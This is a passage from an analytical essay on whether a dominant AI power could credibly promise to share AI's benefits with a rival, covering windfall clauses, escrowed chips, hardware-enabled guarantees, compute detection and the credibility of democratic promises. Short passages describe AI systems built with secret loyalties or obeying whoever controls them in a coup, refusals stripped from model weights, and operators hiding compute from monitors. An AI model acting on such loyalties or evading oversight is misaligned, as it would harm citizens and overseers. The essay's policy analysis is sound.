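The laggard would also need a programme it could restart. *Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests that China might halt some frontier development without fully dismantling its programme, so that it could resume if the US broke the deal. But a paused programme becomes a weaker threat every year as the leader advances, unless the leader shares enough to keep the gap constant.

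### Handing over benefits early

A leader could instead hand over part of the benefits before it became dominant. For example, it could give away shares in AI companies, which would probably gain value as the technology improved. OpenAI has discussed giving the US government a 5% stake, worth about $42.6 billion at the company's March valuation, according to The Next Web (2026). China could in principle receive a similar stake. But shareholders depend on the courts and government of the country where the company is based. In 2022 the US and its allies froze about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves, and a dominant US could treat Chinese shareholdings the same way. The stake it could credibly leave in Chinese hands would still be limited to δ*L*, which depends on the damage others could do in return.

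Chips and model weights are harder to take back, but they become outdated. Suppose the leader gave the laggard chips equal to half the leader's computing power, then doubled its own every year. After five years, the gift would equal 1.6% of the leader's computing power. Chipmaking equipment would stay useful for longer, so the leader would be reluctant to part with it.

Companies could also make early promises. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposed that AI companies commit to donating part of any enormous future profits, and that they make this commitment before any of them has a serious prospect of earning such profits. A company would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1% of gross world product, the world economy's total output. It would owe 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% of those between 1% and 10%, and 50% of anything above that. A company that earned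 $5 trillion in 2060, when the paper assumes gross world product would be $268 trillion, would owe about $488 billion, just under a tenth of its profits.

The promise would be cheap to make. If a company in 2019 had a 1% chance of owing that much every year from 2060, and discounted future costs by 10% a year, the expected cost would be only about $649 million. A company might therefore sign early, but it would have a strong reason to get out of the promise once it owed about 750 times as much every year. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that companies would find loopholes or refuse to pay. A later legal analysis, *The Windfall Clause Has a Remedies Problem*, argues that there would be no satisfactory remedy if a developer broke the contract.

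No leading AI company appears to have signed such a clause, and the Future of Life Institute describes it as a proposal. A related plan for a fund owned by all of humanity led to the Windfall Trust, which now develops policy tools for governments, according to its *Introducing the Windfall Policy Atlas*. Even a well-enforced clause would bind only the company, so its government could still tax the windfall or forbid sending any of it to China.

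Microsoft and OpenAI had a contract that depended on AGI, but they changed its terms before AGI arrived. For years, Microsoft was due to lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. Willison (2026) recounts in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that the companies at one point reportedly defined AGI as systems that could earn about $100 billion in profit. In October 2025 they agreed that an expert panel would verify any claim to have reached AGI. In April 2026 they agreed new terms, under which payments no longer depended on OpenAI's technological progress.

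Microsoft and OpenAI renegotiated while each still needed the other. A laggard that had to renegotiate with a dominant leader would have much less choice. A promise to share "once we have won" would also need a trigger that both governments could recognise, and the leader would have reason to claim it hadn't won yet.

The two governments could also settle terms before anyone deploys the most advanced systems. They might quickly agree to allow drug research, but would find it harder to agree on fundamental physics, which could lead to cheap energy or new weapons. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) goes further and drafts a treaty in which the US and China would lead a coalition to stop AI from advancing towards superintelligence. The country ahead in AI would have to give up its chance of dominance, which it might do if its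 fear of losing control of superintelligence outweighed its desire to have it first.

### Leaving a deposit abroad

Putting American assets in escrow raises the problem of when to return them. Patell and Guest point out that if the US could recover them on a fixed date, it could wait until the day after to break its promise. They suggest depositing AI chips, which the US could house in a country it doesn't control and keep using remotely, so it would never need them back. If the US turned on a rival, the host could seize or destroy the chips. A dominant US might try to take them by force, but it would have to strike its rival and secure the chips at the same time.

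The value of this deposit as a guarantee depends on how fast the leader could replace the chips. Suppose the chips produce 30% of the leader's output, and the host destroys them one period after the leader breaks its word. With δ at 0.9, the leader could credibly promise a share of 0.27 if it could never replace the chips, but only about 0.05 if replacing them took two periods. A leader with superhuman AI and its own chip factories might replace them quickly.

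A deposit that is politically acceptable today could soon become trivial, so Patell and Guest suggest increasing it as the American economy grows, or depositing things that AI can't make more of, such as prized historical artefacts. But a president seems unlikely to give up world dominance to recover an artefact, even the Declaration of Independence.

Finding a host would also be difficult, because it would have to be willing to defy a dominant US, and the US would have to trust it not to seize the chips on a false pretext. The Emirates already host American data centres, but they rely on American protection. China would be the most motivated host, but putting the chips there would come close to giving away part of the lead. A more modest plan would keep the deposit in place for a set number of years after the US reached an agreed level of AI, to give China time to catch up or negotiate.

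An automatic penalty wouldn't depend on a host's courage. Patell and Guest give the example of a switch that would cut power to crucial military data centres if it detected an American first strike. They compare it to the "snapback" in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, under which UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them off. Britain, France and Germany triggered the snapback in 2025 and the sanctions returned, although Russia and China refused to recognise them. The switch would work whether or not other countries recognised it, but a false alarm could leave the US defenceless, so its enemies would have good reason to cause one.

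### Limits built into the technology

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider putting AI chips in tamper-resistant enclosures with a security processor. The processor could report what the chip had done or block forbidden work. It would accept new rules only if all or most of the participating governments had cryptographically signed them, so a dominant US could not cancel a limit on these chips by itself. It could start making chips without the processor, but that would give other countries some time to react.

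Aarne and Petrie distinguish guarantees about the balance of power from guarantees about sovereignty. A balance-of-power guarantee stops any state from getting too far ahead, for example by capping its computing power or making it share its best models. A sovereignty guarantee lets the leader pull ahead but limits what it can do to others, for example by ruling out technology that would undermine their nuclear deterrents. Leaders would much prefer to offer a sovereignty guarantee. Laggards may hold out for a balance of power, because nobody can list in advance every technology that might threaten them, and by the time a new one appeared, they could be too far behind to demand a ban.

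The same hardware could make sharing harder to reverse. The leader could put a model on the laggard's chips that the leader could neither withdraw nor monitor in use. The hardware would stop the laggard from copying the weights or removing the safeguards. China would then have more lasting access than it would through an American company's servers, and the US would not have to give its rival a model that it could develop further.

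Both sides would have to trust the processor. People have long suspected the US National Security Agency of weakening two American encryption standards, so China would worry about hidden flaws in an American design. One solution is for each bloc to supply its own processor and for the chip to lock if the two disagree. Inspectors could also test a random sample. If they tested one device in every 1,000, they would have a 63% chance of catching at least one of 1,000 tampered devices.

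Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, assessed 20 hardware mechanisms and found that those most needed for treaties are the least mature. Cloud companies already record how customers use their chips, and software can recognise AI training with 95% accuracy when the data centre cooperates. But nobody has systematically tested that software against operators trying to hide their activity. Ansari cites an estimate that secure meters on the chips themselves would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely. Even if work began at the end of 2026, the meters would not be in wide use until between 2032 and 2034, which would be too late if a power gained dominance within the next few years.

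The leader could also limit its AI systems. Matthijs Maas and Tobi Olasunkanmi have proposed "treaty-following AI", which *Mind The Gap* (2026) describes as agents that obey their users but refuse to violate a designated treaty. Before acting, the AI would reason about whether the treaty allowed the action. If the treaty protected sovereignty, the system would refuse a president's order to disable China's government. This assumes that the AI can interpret the treaty and will act on its interpretation.

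Patell and Guest are cautious about similar plans to write respect for sovereignty into model specifications. Users can often get AI systems to do things their developers tried to prevent, and anyone who has a model's weights can cheaply remove its tendency to refuse. The US would have the weights, so China would need proof that nobody had altered the model since the last inspection. Even if an AI never helped with an attack, it might invent a sensor or material that people later used in one. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) also warns that commitments by AI systems could enable extortion and brinkmanship, and leave people without a way to step back from a crisis.

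Weapons could have built-in limits as well. In 1987 Drexler suggested that new technology might allow "active shields", weapons that work only in defence. A drone that switched itself off outside its own country's airspace would be fairly simple to make, since it would only have to track its location. A weapon that fires only after an enemy attack has to detect an attack, and both sides would have reason to deceive it. These limits would also have to cover most of the leader's arsenal. A purely defensive missile shield would make China less safe if the US still had nuclear missiles to fire from behind it.

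Inspectors would also have to tell military AI from civilian AI. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would make the two easier to distinguish, for example by requiring different hardware or watermarks. They think companies would join to keep access to profitable markets.

### Hidden programmes and successor systems

Limits on known chips and AI systems would do little to constrain a leader that secretly had others. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, conclude that satellites and other methods can find most data centres with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents. Data centres of that size use about 10 megawatts or more and have distinctive cooling equipment. One image classifier found every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts but none below. A site with 100 H100-equivalents could fit in a 12-metre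 container.

If a government hid its chips, even sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents might escape detection. Researchers had traced 15.7 million of about 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think many of the rest are traceable too, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. These estimates rely on public information, and intelligence agencies may do better. But the draft treaty to prevent superintelligence would monitor clusters as small as 16 H100s, more than 600 times smaller than the sites satellites can reliably find.

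New chips are easier to track. TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced ones, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines. If inspectors tracked every new chip from the factory, they would only have to find the hidden stock that existed when the agreement began. That is a reason to sign early, before the hidden stock grows. Another is that better algorithms reduce the computing power needed to build a dangerous system.

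China could more easily check a US promise to share than a promise to hold back, because it would know whether money or chips had arrived. It would have more trouble telling whether the US was withholding better models than the ones it shared. Stafford and Trager think a leader could probably hide its best discoveries only while it wasn't making money from them. Military uses might stay hidden for longer.

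AI systems already help to build their successors, so limits on one generation may not carry over to the next. Patell and Guest consider designing each system to help build a new one only if the new one has the same limits. They think this would be extremely difficult. It could also be dangerous if it worked, because people might later need to change the goals of AI systems, and the same method could make a bad rule permanent.

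### Sharing control

The leader and the laggard could also make some decisions jointly. Aarne and Petrie discuss letting each bloc switch off much of the other's AI computing power, or veto training runs that would advance the frontier. They expect the laggard to use its veto infrequently, and to use the possibility of a veto to bargain for slower progress or more sharing. The two blocs could also move all frontier development into a single international project, which might grow out of these more limited arrangements.

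The draft treaty would set up an executive council with the US and China as its first members. But after a power shift, a seat on the council matters only if the leader can't ignore its votes. The other members would need a physical way to stop the leader, such as the ability to switch off its chips. If the US were the leader and its economy ran largely on AI, this would let China shut down much of the American economy, so the US would want strong protection against blackmail.

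In 1946 the US offered to put nuclear technology, which it then monopolised, under international control. In March a committee under Dean Acheson, with advisers led by David Lilienthal, proposed an international body that would control the world's uranium and run all dangerous nuclear plants. The body would spread the plants among different countries, so that if one government seized those on its territory, others would still have theirs. In June, Bernard Baruch presented a tougher version to the United Nations. Under his plan, no country could veto the punishment of a violator, and the US would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only once the system of control was working.

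Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. States would first ban nuclear weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, then work out the controls. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have had to admit inspectors and give up its own bomb project while the US still had bombs, relying on the Americans to keep their word. Gromyko's plan would have required the US to disarm without knowing whether the Soviets were secretly building a bomb. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but without Soviet support it went no further. A different order might not have produced an agreement, since Stalin had begun a crash programme to build a bomb in 1945 and might not have accepted any terms.

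A plan to win the AI race and share afterwards follows Baruch's order, in which the laggard gives up its programme before the leader gives up its advantage. The US could instead borrow Acheson and Lilienthal's idea of dispersing plants across countries, and put some of a joint project's data centres in China before China stopped racing. China would then already have those data centres if the deal collapsed. The US government is far from agreeing to this, since it now restricts even the renting of chips to Chinese companies.

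## Whether democracies make more credible promises

Most of these binding arrangements don't exist yet, so if the United States or China promised today to share the benefits of AI, other countries would have to judge the promise largely by the political system behind it. Many political scientists think democracies make more credible promises because voters, legislatures and courts can punish a leader who breaks one. If they are right, a promise from a coalition of democracies like the one Amodei proposes would be more credible than one from a dominant China.

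### The case for a democratic advantage

The best-known argument began as a theory about threats. Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, modelled a crisis as a contest of endurance in which each leader can attack, back down or escalate at any moment. A leader who escalates in public and then backs down loses support at home, and the loss grows the longer the confrontation has lasted. Fearon called these losses audience costs. They make public threats informative, because a leader who doesn't intend to fight has a reason not to threaten. He expected audience costs to be higher in democracies, where voters can remove a leader who has embarrassed the country. A president who publicly promised to share AI's benefits with China might similarly fear losing voters' support if he broke his word.

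Another argument comes from the history of government debt. Seventeenth-century English kings were bad at repaying loans, so few people wanted to lend to them. In *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989), Douglass North and Barry Weingast argued that the revolution of 1688 changed this by requiring the king to get Parliament's consent to raise taxes or alter the terms of a loan. The government's debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. Kenneth Schultz and Weingast later argued that cheaper credit helped Britain outlast France in the eighteenth century and the United States outlast the Soviet Union.

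English lenders, however, had allies in Parliament, while China would have none in Congress. The political scientist David Stasavage has argued that the lenders trusted the government more when the Whigs, the party closest to them, were in power.

Parliament's power over loans made it a veto player, a body that can block a change of policy. Whether veto players help a promise depends on what happens if nobody acts. Suppose American payments to China continue unless the president, the House and the Senate all agree to end them, and each is 20% likely to want that in a given year. If they decide independently, the payments have a 99% chance of surviving the year. If all three must instead approve the money every year, and each is 80% likely to do so, the chance is 51%. Parliament protected lenders by setting aside particular taxes to pay the interest on particular loans, whereas Congress normally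 votes on foreign aid every year, as in the second case.

Charles Lipson added in *Reliable Partners* (2003) that democracies find it hard to hide a plan to cheat, because they debate policy openly and have a free press. Chinese diplomats can read American budgets and watch congressional hearings. They would probably get some warning that the United States was about to stop sharing, but after a power shift they might be unable to do much in response.

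In *After Victory* (2001), John Ikenberry considered a state that has just won a war, the situation closest to AI dominance. After 1945 the United States produced about half of the world's manufactured goods, yet it tied itself to weaker countries through NATO and new economic institutions. Ikenberry argues that a winner gives up some freedom of action so that others will cooperate willingly and the arrangements it likes will last after its power declines. A democracy can limit itself more convincingly because foreign governments can lobby inside its political system.

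The United States made that bargain with allies whose help it wanted against the Soviet Union, not with the Soviet Union. It also dropped a central part of the bargain in August 1971, when President Nixon stopped exchanging other governments' dollars for gold without consulting them. A state with a decisive strategic advantage would need allies less than the United States did in 1945 and would have less reason to plan for its own decline.

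### Evidence from alliances

Military alliances offer the largest set of international promises that researchers can check. Brett Ashley Leeds, in *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (2003), found that states kept their alliance commitments about 75% of the time. Democracies were less likely than other states to break them, while major powers and states whose power had changed since signing were more likely to. A dominant United States would be a democracy, but it would also be a major power whose power had changed since it made its promise.

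In the running example, suppose China thinks an American promise of a 0.4 share has a 75% chance of holding, which gives it an expected share of 0.3. If China puts the chance of American dominance at 50%, waiting is worth 4.6, more than the 4 it expects from war. If it puts the chance at 90%, waiting is worth only 3.88. Even a promise as reliable as the average alliance could therefore fail to prevent an attack. The 75% is probably too high for this promise, since governments mostly form alliances that they expect to want to honour.

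Changes of leader do seem to disrupt democracies' commitments less. Leeds, Mattes and Vogel (2009), in *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments*, found that a new leader with different domestic supporters endangered alliances less in democracies than in other states. Leeds and Mattes (2022), in *Domestic Interests, Democracy, and Foreign Policy Change*, argue that democratic elections and policymaking rules give new leaders less reason and less opportunity to change course. Similarly, Rosendorff and Smith (2015) found that a new leader greatly increased the risk of a World Trade Organization dispute in autocracies but not in democracies, although democracies started more disputes overall.

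Erik Gartzke and Kristian Gleditsch reached the opposite conclusion about alliances. In a 2004 article, they reported that democracies were less likely than other states to come to the aid of allies at war. They suggested that the people who want an alliance may have lost control of policy by the time it requires a sacrifice. This would be a serious problem for a promise to share, which might not require a sacrifice until years after the president who made it had left office.

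Researchers also dispute why democracies appear more reliable. *Careful Commitments* attributes some of it to democracies promising less. A promise to share the benefits of superintelligence would be about as sweeping a commitment as a government could make. In *Taking Democratic Differences Seriously*, Gibler and Nieman found that democracies were no more reliable than other allies once they also modelled how states develop. They argue that a peaceful neighbourhood helps a country become democratic and also makes its alliances easier to honour. They conclude that a state's strategic environment is a better predictor of whether it will keep its word than its type of government. If they are right, that is another reason to discount the promises that the United States kept while other great powers could retaliate.

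### Whether voters punish broken threats

The evidence on audience costs is weaker still. Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, searched crises since 1945 for leaders who suffered at home for failing to carry out a threat, and found hardly any. Leaders usually kept their threats vague enough to back out of. Voters cared more about whether a policy worked than whether it matched the leader's words. In these crises, no public that opposed using force punished a leader for not using it.

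Defenders of the theory reply that leaders avoid threats they might have to abandon, so audience costs could be powerful even if researchers rarely observe them. But leaders do sometimes abandon threats, and Snyder and Borghard note that when they do, they can often say that circumstances have changed. The Reagan administration, for example, dropped a threat against Nicaragua after learning that the Soviet Union was not sending MiG fighters there. A president who no longer wanted to share AI could likewise point to many changes in circumstances.

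Some statistical studies had found that democracies' threats were more successful than those of other states. Alexander Downes and Todd Sechser objected in 2012 that the standard datasets included many disputes in which nobody had made a threat. In a dataset of 210 demands backed by threats of force, made between 1918 and 2001, they found no clear advantage for democracies.

For audience costs to reassure China, Chinese leaders would also have to believe in them. In *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*, Takei, Moon and Imada (2026) asked 1,404 Americans about a fictional country that threatened to remove an American military base by force and then did nothing. Participants expected the foreign leader's approval at home to be 28.6 percentage points lower than if he had made no threat. But they expected a drop of 27.1 points for a democratic leader and 30.0 for a dictator, a difference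 small enough to be due to chance. Participants also found the two leaders' threats about equally believable.

So people may well understand that leaders face punishment for bluffing without thinking that democratic leaders face more of it. They may be right. Jessica Weeks has argued that in most autocracies, senior officials can also punish leaders by removing them. Her exceptions include regimes where one person has gained control over those officials.

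### Promising to give something away

Voters have less reason to punish a president for breaking a promise to share than for backing down from a threat, because voters would keep what the president had promised China. If Snyder and Borghard are right that voters care mostly about results, many would forgive the broken promise and some would welcome it.

Voters could still punish a cheating leader out of self-interest if the cheating lost them something. *The Impact of Leadership Turnover and Domestic Institutions on International Cooperation* models foreign governments that refuse to cooperate with a leader who has cheated until that leader leaves office. Citizens then remove the leader if they would lose less by doing so than by going without the cooperation. Suppose voters would lose 0.1 units by removing a president. They remove the president if cooperation with other countries is worth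 0.3 units, but not if AI has made their country so self-sufficient that cooperation is worth only 0.02. Elections therefore add little to the credibility of the promise once *L*, the damage that others can do to a dominant leader, is small.

A few experiments have tested promises of restraint. In 2015, Jack Levy and colleagues found that Americans disapproved of a president who promised to stay out of a conflict and then joined it, but a 2023 replication did not find the same effect. Foreign audiences seem to react more consistently. In a survey reported in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (2021), Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro found that Americans were less willing to believe a Chinese assurance after learning that China had broken earlier ones. They point out that even a threat depends on such assurances, because it works only if the target believes it will be left alone once it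 complies.

Patell and Guest cite a later experiment by Takei, who asked 1,515 Americans in May 2024 to imagine that China or Japan had announced a massive military build-up. Some of them also read that the build-up broke an earlier commitment to peace or military restraint. Reading this reduced the share who thought they would believe China's future commitments by 18 percentage points. The drop for Japan was only 5 points and could have been due to chance. Both drops were clear on a four-point scale of belief, but China's was still more than twice as large.

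The participants judged a rival more harshly than an ally for the same behaviour. If people in Japan or Britain judged the United States the same way, they would be fairly forgiving of a broken promise to China. Allies are also the countries whose good opinion a dominant United States would be most likely to value. Learning about the broken commitment also didn't clearly reduce Americans' willingness to work with either government. Neither country in the experiment had promised to hand over anything valuable, so the results are only indirect evidence about a promise to share.

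### Democracies and preventive war

Some scholars think democracies are also less likely to attack a rising rival. Randall Schweller argued in 1992 that, among great powers, only non-democracies had fought preventive wars. He expected a declining democracy to accommodate a rising democracy and to form defensive alliances against a rising autocracy. American restraint towards the Soviet Union in the late 1940s fits his claim.

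Jack Levy challenged Schweller's theory in *Preventive War and Democratic Politics* (2008), arguing that democracies have sometimes used force, or seriously considered it, for preventive reasons. Examples include Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's reactor and the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. Schweller could answer that his theory doesn't cover these cases because neither was a war between great powers. But a country with an AGI monopoly might see its rivals much as the United States saw Iraq, as countries it could defeat with acceptable losses.

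The narrower claim that democracies do not fight preventive wars against each other is easier to defend. *Ballots and Blackmail* finds that pairs of democracies are also significantly less likely than other pairs of states to coerce each other with threats. This might reassure Britain or Japan about American dominance, but it would not reassure China, which is not a democracy and whose leaders may suspect that American officials would use AI to make it one.

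### American promises after elections

The White House has changed parties 11 times since 1945, so a decades-long promise to share would have to survive several such changes. The best precedent is the Panama Canal. President Carter signed treaties in 1977 to hand the canal to Panama by the end of 1999, and the Senate approved them by one vote more than it needed. Ronald Reagan had campaigned against giving up the canal but kept to the treaties as president, and the United States handed it over on the last day of 1999.

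Panama could not have taken the canal by force, although American officials worried about sabotage and opinion in Latin America. The treaties also set a date, so a president who wanted to keep the canal would have had to act to stop the transfer. Even so, Trump said in his January 2025 inaugural address that the United States would take the canal back.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 is a less reassuring precedent. It barred the United States and the Soviet Union from building nationwide missile defences, which kept each exposed to the other's retaliation. The treaty survived three changes of party in the White House. In December 2001, with Russia far weaker than the Soviet Union had been, President George W. Bush gave the six months' notice required to withdraw. He did not seek the consent of the Senate, which had approved the treaty by 88 votes to 2, and a federal judge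 dismissed a lawsuit by 32 members of the House challenging the withdrawal.

Bush withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty legally, saying the United States needed defences against smaller states with missiles. Still, the United States dropped a limit on its own power after Russia had lost much of its ability to object. Russia's main response was to abandon START II, an arms treaty that had never come into force.

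In the Iran nuclear deal of 2015, the United States promised Iran relief from sanctions. Before getting most of that relief, Iran shipped out almost all of its enriched uranium and filled the core of a reactor with concrete. Trump left the deal in May 2018 and restored the sanctions, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. President Obama had never submitted the deal to the Senate as a treaty, so Trump could leave without asking Congress. Polls suggested that most Americans wanted to stay in, but the issue played little part in Trump's defeat in 2020. Voters returned him to office in 2024, and he ordered the strikes on Iran's enrichment sites the following year.

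American policy on climate change has reversed each time the presidency has changed parties since 2017. Trump announced that year that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement, and it was out by November 2020. Biden rejoined in February 2021. Trump ordered another withdrawal on his first day back in office, and it took effect in January 2026. That month he also ordered the United States out of the UN climate convention. The Senate had approved that treaty in 1992, so Senate approval doesn't guarantee that the United States will stay in an agreement.

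US pledges of climate aid are a relevant precedent for a promise to share. Obama and Biden each pledged $3 billion to the Green Climate Fund, which helps poorer countries cut emissions and adapt to climate change. The United States had paid $2 billion when Trump cancelled the remaining $4 billion in 2025. Countries that had planned around the full $6 billion would have found that only a third of it was paid.

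These cases are not a fair sample, because broken promises attract more attention than the many agreements the United States honours. But China would mainly want to know whether the United States keeps promises that require it to give up a lot to an adversary. The sanctions relief was such a promise, and any offer to share AI would be another.

### Chinese promises by the same standard

Xi Jinping has led China since 2012 and removed the presidential term limit in 2018. His promises do not depend on the next election, so he can plausibly make some that an American president can't. But fewer people could stop him from changing his mind.

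Suppose each change of leader carries a 25% risk that the new leader will cancel a promise. Over 24 years, an American promise that faces three changes has a 42% chance of surviving. A Chinese promise that faces only one has a 75% chance, provided that the leaders never change their minds in office. If they have a 3% chance of doing so each year, the figure falls to 36%, and if they have a 1% chance, it falls to 59%. Long tenure is therefore an advantage only if the leader is fairly steady, which outsiders have few ways to judge.

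China made its best-known long-term promise in a 1984 treaty with Britain, agreeing to leave Hong Kong's way of life and freedoms unchanged for 50 years after taking over the city in 1997. Hong Kong's economy was about 18% as large as mainland China's at the handover, but less than 3% by 2020. That year Beijing imposed a national security law without going through the city's legislature, and the authorities used it to jail or silence much of the opposition. Chinese officials say the law restored order after the protests of 2019 and that the treaty gives Britain no say in the matter. Like the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty, the change came after the other party had lost most of its leverage.

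Xi also said at the White House in 2015 that China did not intend to militarise the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea. Within three years it had reportedly put missiles there. Beijing called its deployments defensive and blamed American naval patrols for the tension.

China has a better record on its land borders. The political scientist Taylor Fravel found that China had offered substantial concessions in 17 of its 23 territorial disputes since 1949, often accepting less than half of the disputed land. But it usually compromised when its government faced unrest at home and wanted its neighbours' help, which a dominant China would need less.

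China has been the steadier partner on climate because it has stayed in the Paris Agreement throughout. Neither country's history gives the other much reason to rely on a promise that requires a large sacrifice after power has shifted. The American system gives outsiders more warning and more people to lobby, while a promise made under the Chinese system is less likely to lapse because of an election.

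### Whether the checks would survive dominance

The case for trusting a democracy assumes that the leading country will remain democratic. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a small group seize power even in an established democracy. Leaders have always needed soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. AI systems that replaced these people might obey whoever controlled the systems. Developers could also build secret loyalties into AI systems, or a few people could get exclusive access to the most powerful systems for hacking, strategy and weapons design.

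These dangers would grow with the same lead that made the promise to share necessary. Suppose Chinese leaders think a democratic United States has a 60% chance of keeping its promise and an undemocratic one has a 20% chance. If they also see a 25% chance that American democracy will fail during the transition, they would put the overall chance at 50%. China faces the same danger in a different form, since AI could end its leader's dependence on the generals and party officials who might otherwise restrain him.

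American checks on the use of force have already weakened for reasons unrelated to AI. The Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, but presidents often order limited attacks on their own authority. By law they must report to Congress within 48 hours and normally stop within 60 days. Patell and Guest describe how administrations have narrowed even these limits. The Obama administration argued that the 2011 air campaign in Libya did not count as "hostilities", so the 60-day limit did not apply. The Trump administration said it did not need approval for the 2025 strikes on Iran.

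An attack using advanced AI might be over in hours. Patell and Guest point out that a 2014 bill to strengthen Congress's role covered only combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, and an attack by autonomous weapons might meet neither condition. A president can also limit advance notice of a covert operation to a few congressional leaders in extraordinary circumstances, or give no notice and explain later. Patell and Guest suggest closing these gaps and requiring the president to consult Congress before using force against another state. Several broader bills have failed, and a later Congress could repeal any law that passed.

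Better war powers would in any case protect China only from attack, and not from a president who simply stopped sharing.

The companies that own the technology are another possible check. The Pentagon has awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, which Patell and Guest cite as a sign that the government could buy strategic capabilities from companies that remain independent. Such a company could act as a useful veto player by refusing to help the government threaten other countries. But it could also cut off Chinese customers by changing its terms of service. American voters can remove a president who breaks a promise if they want to, but they don't choose who runs an AI company.
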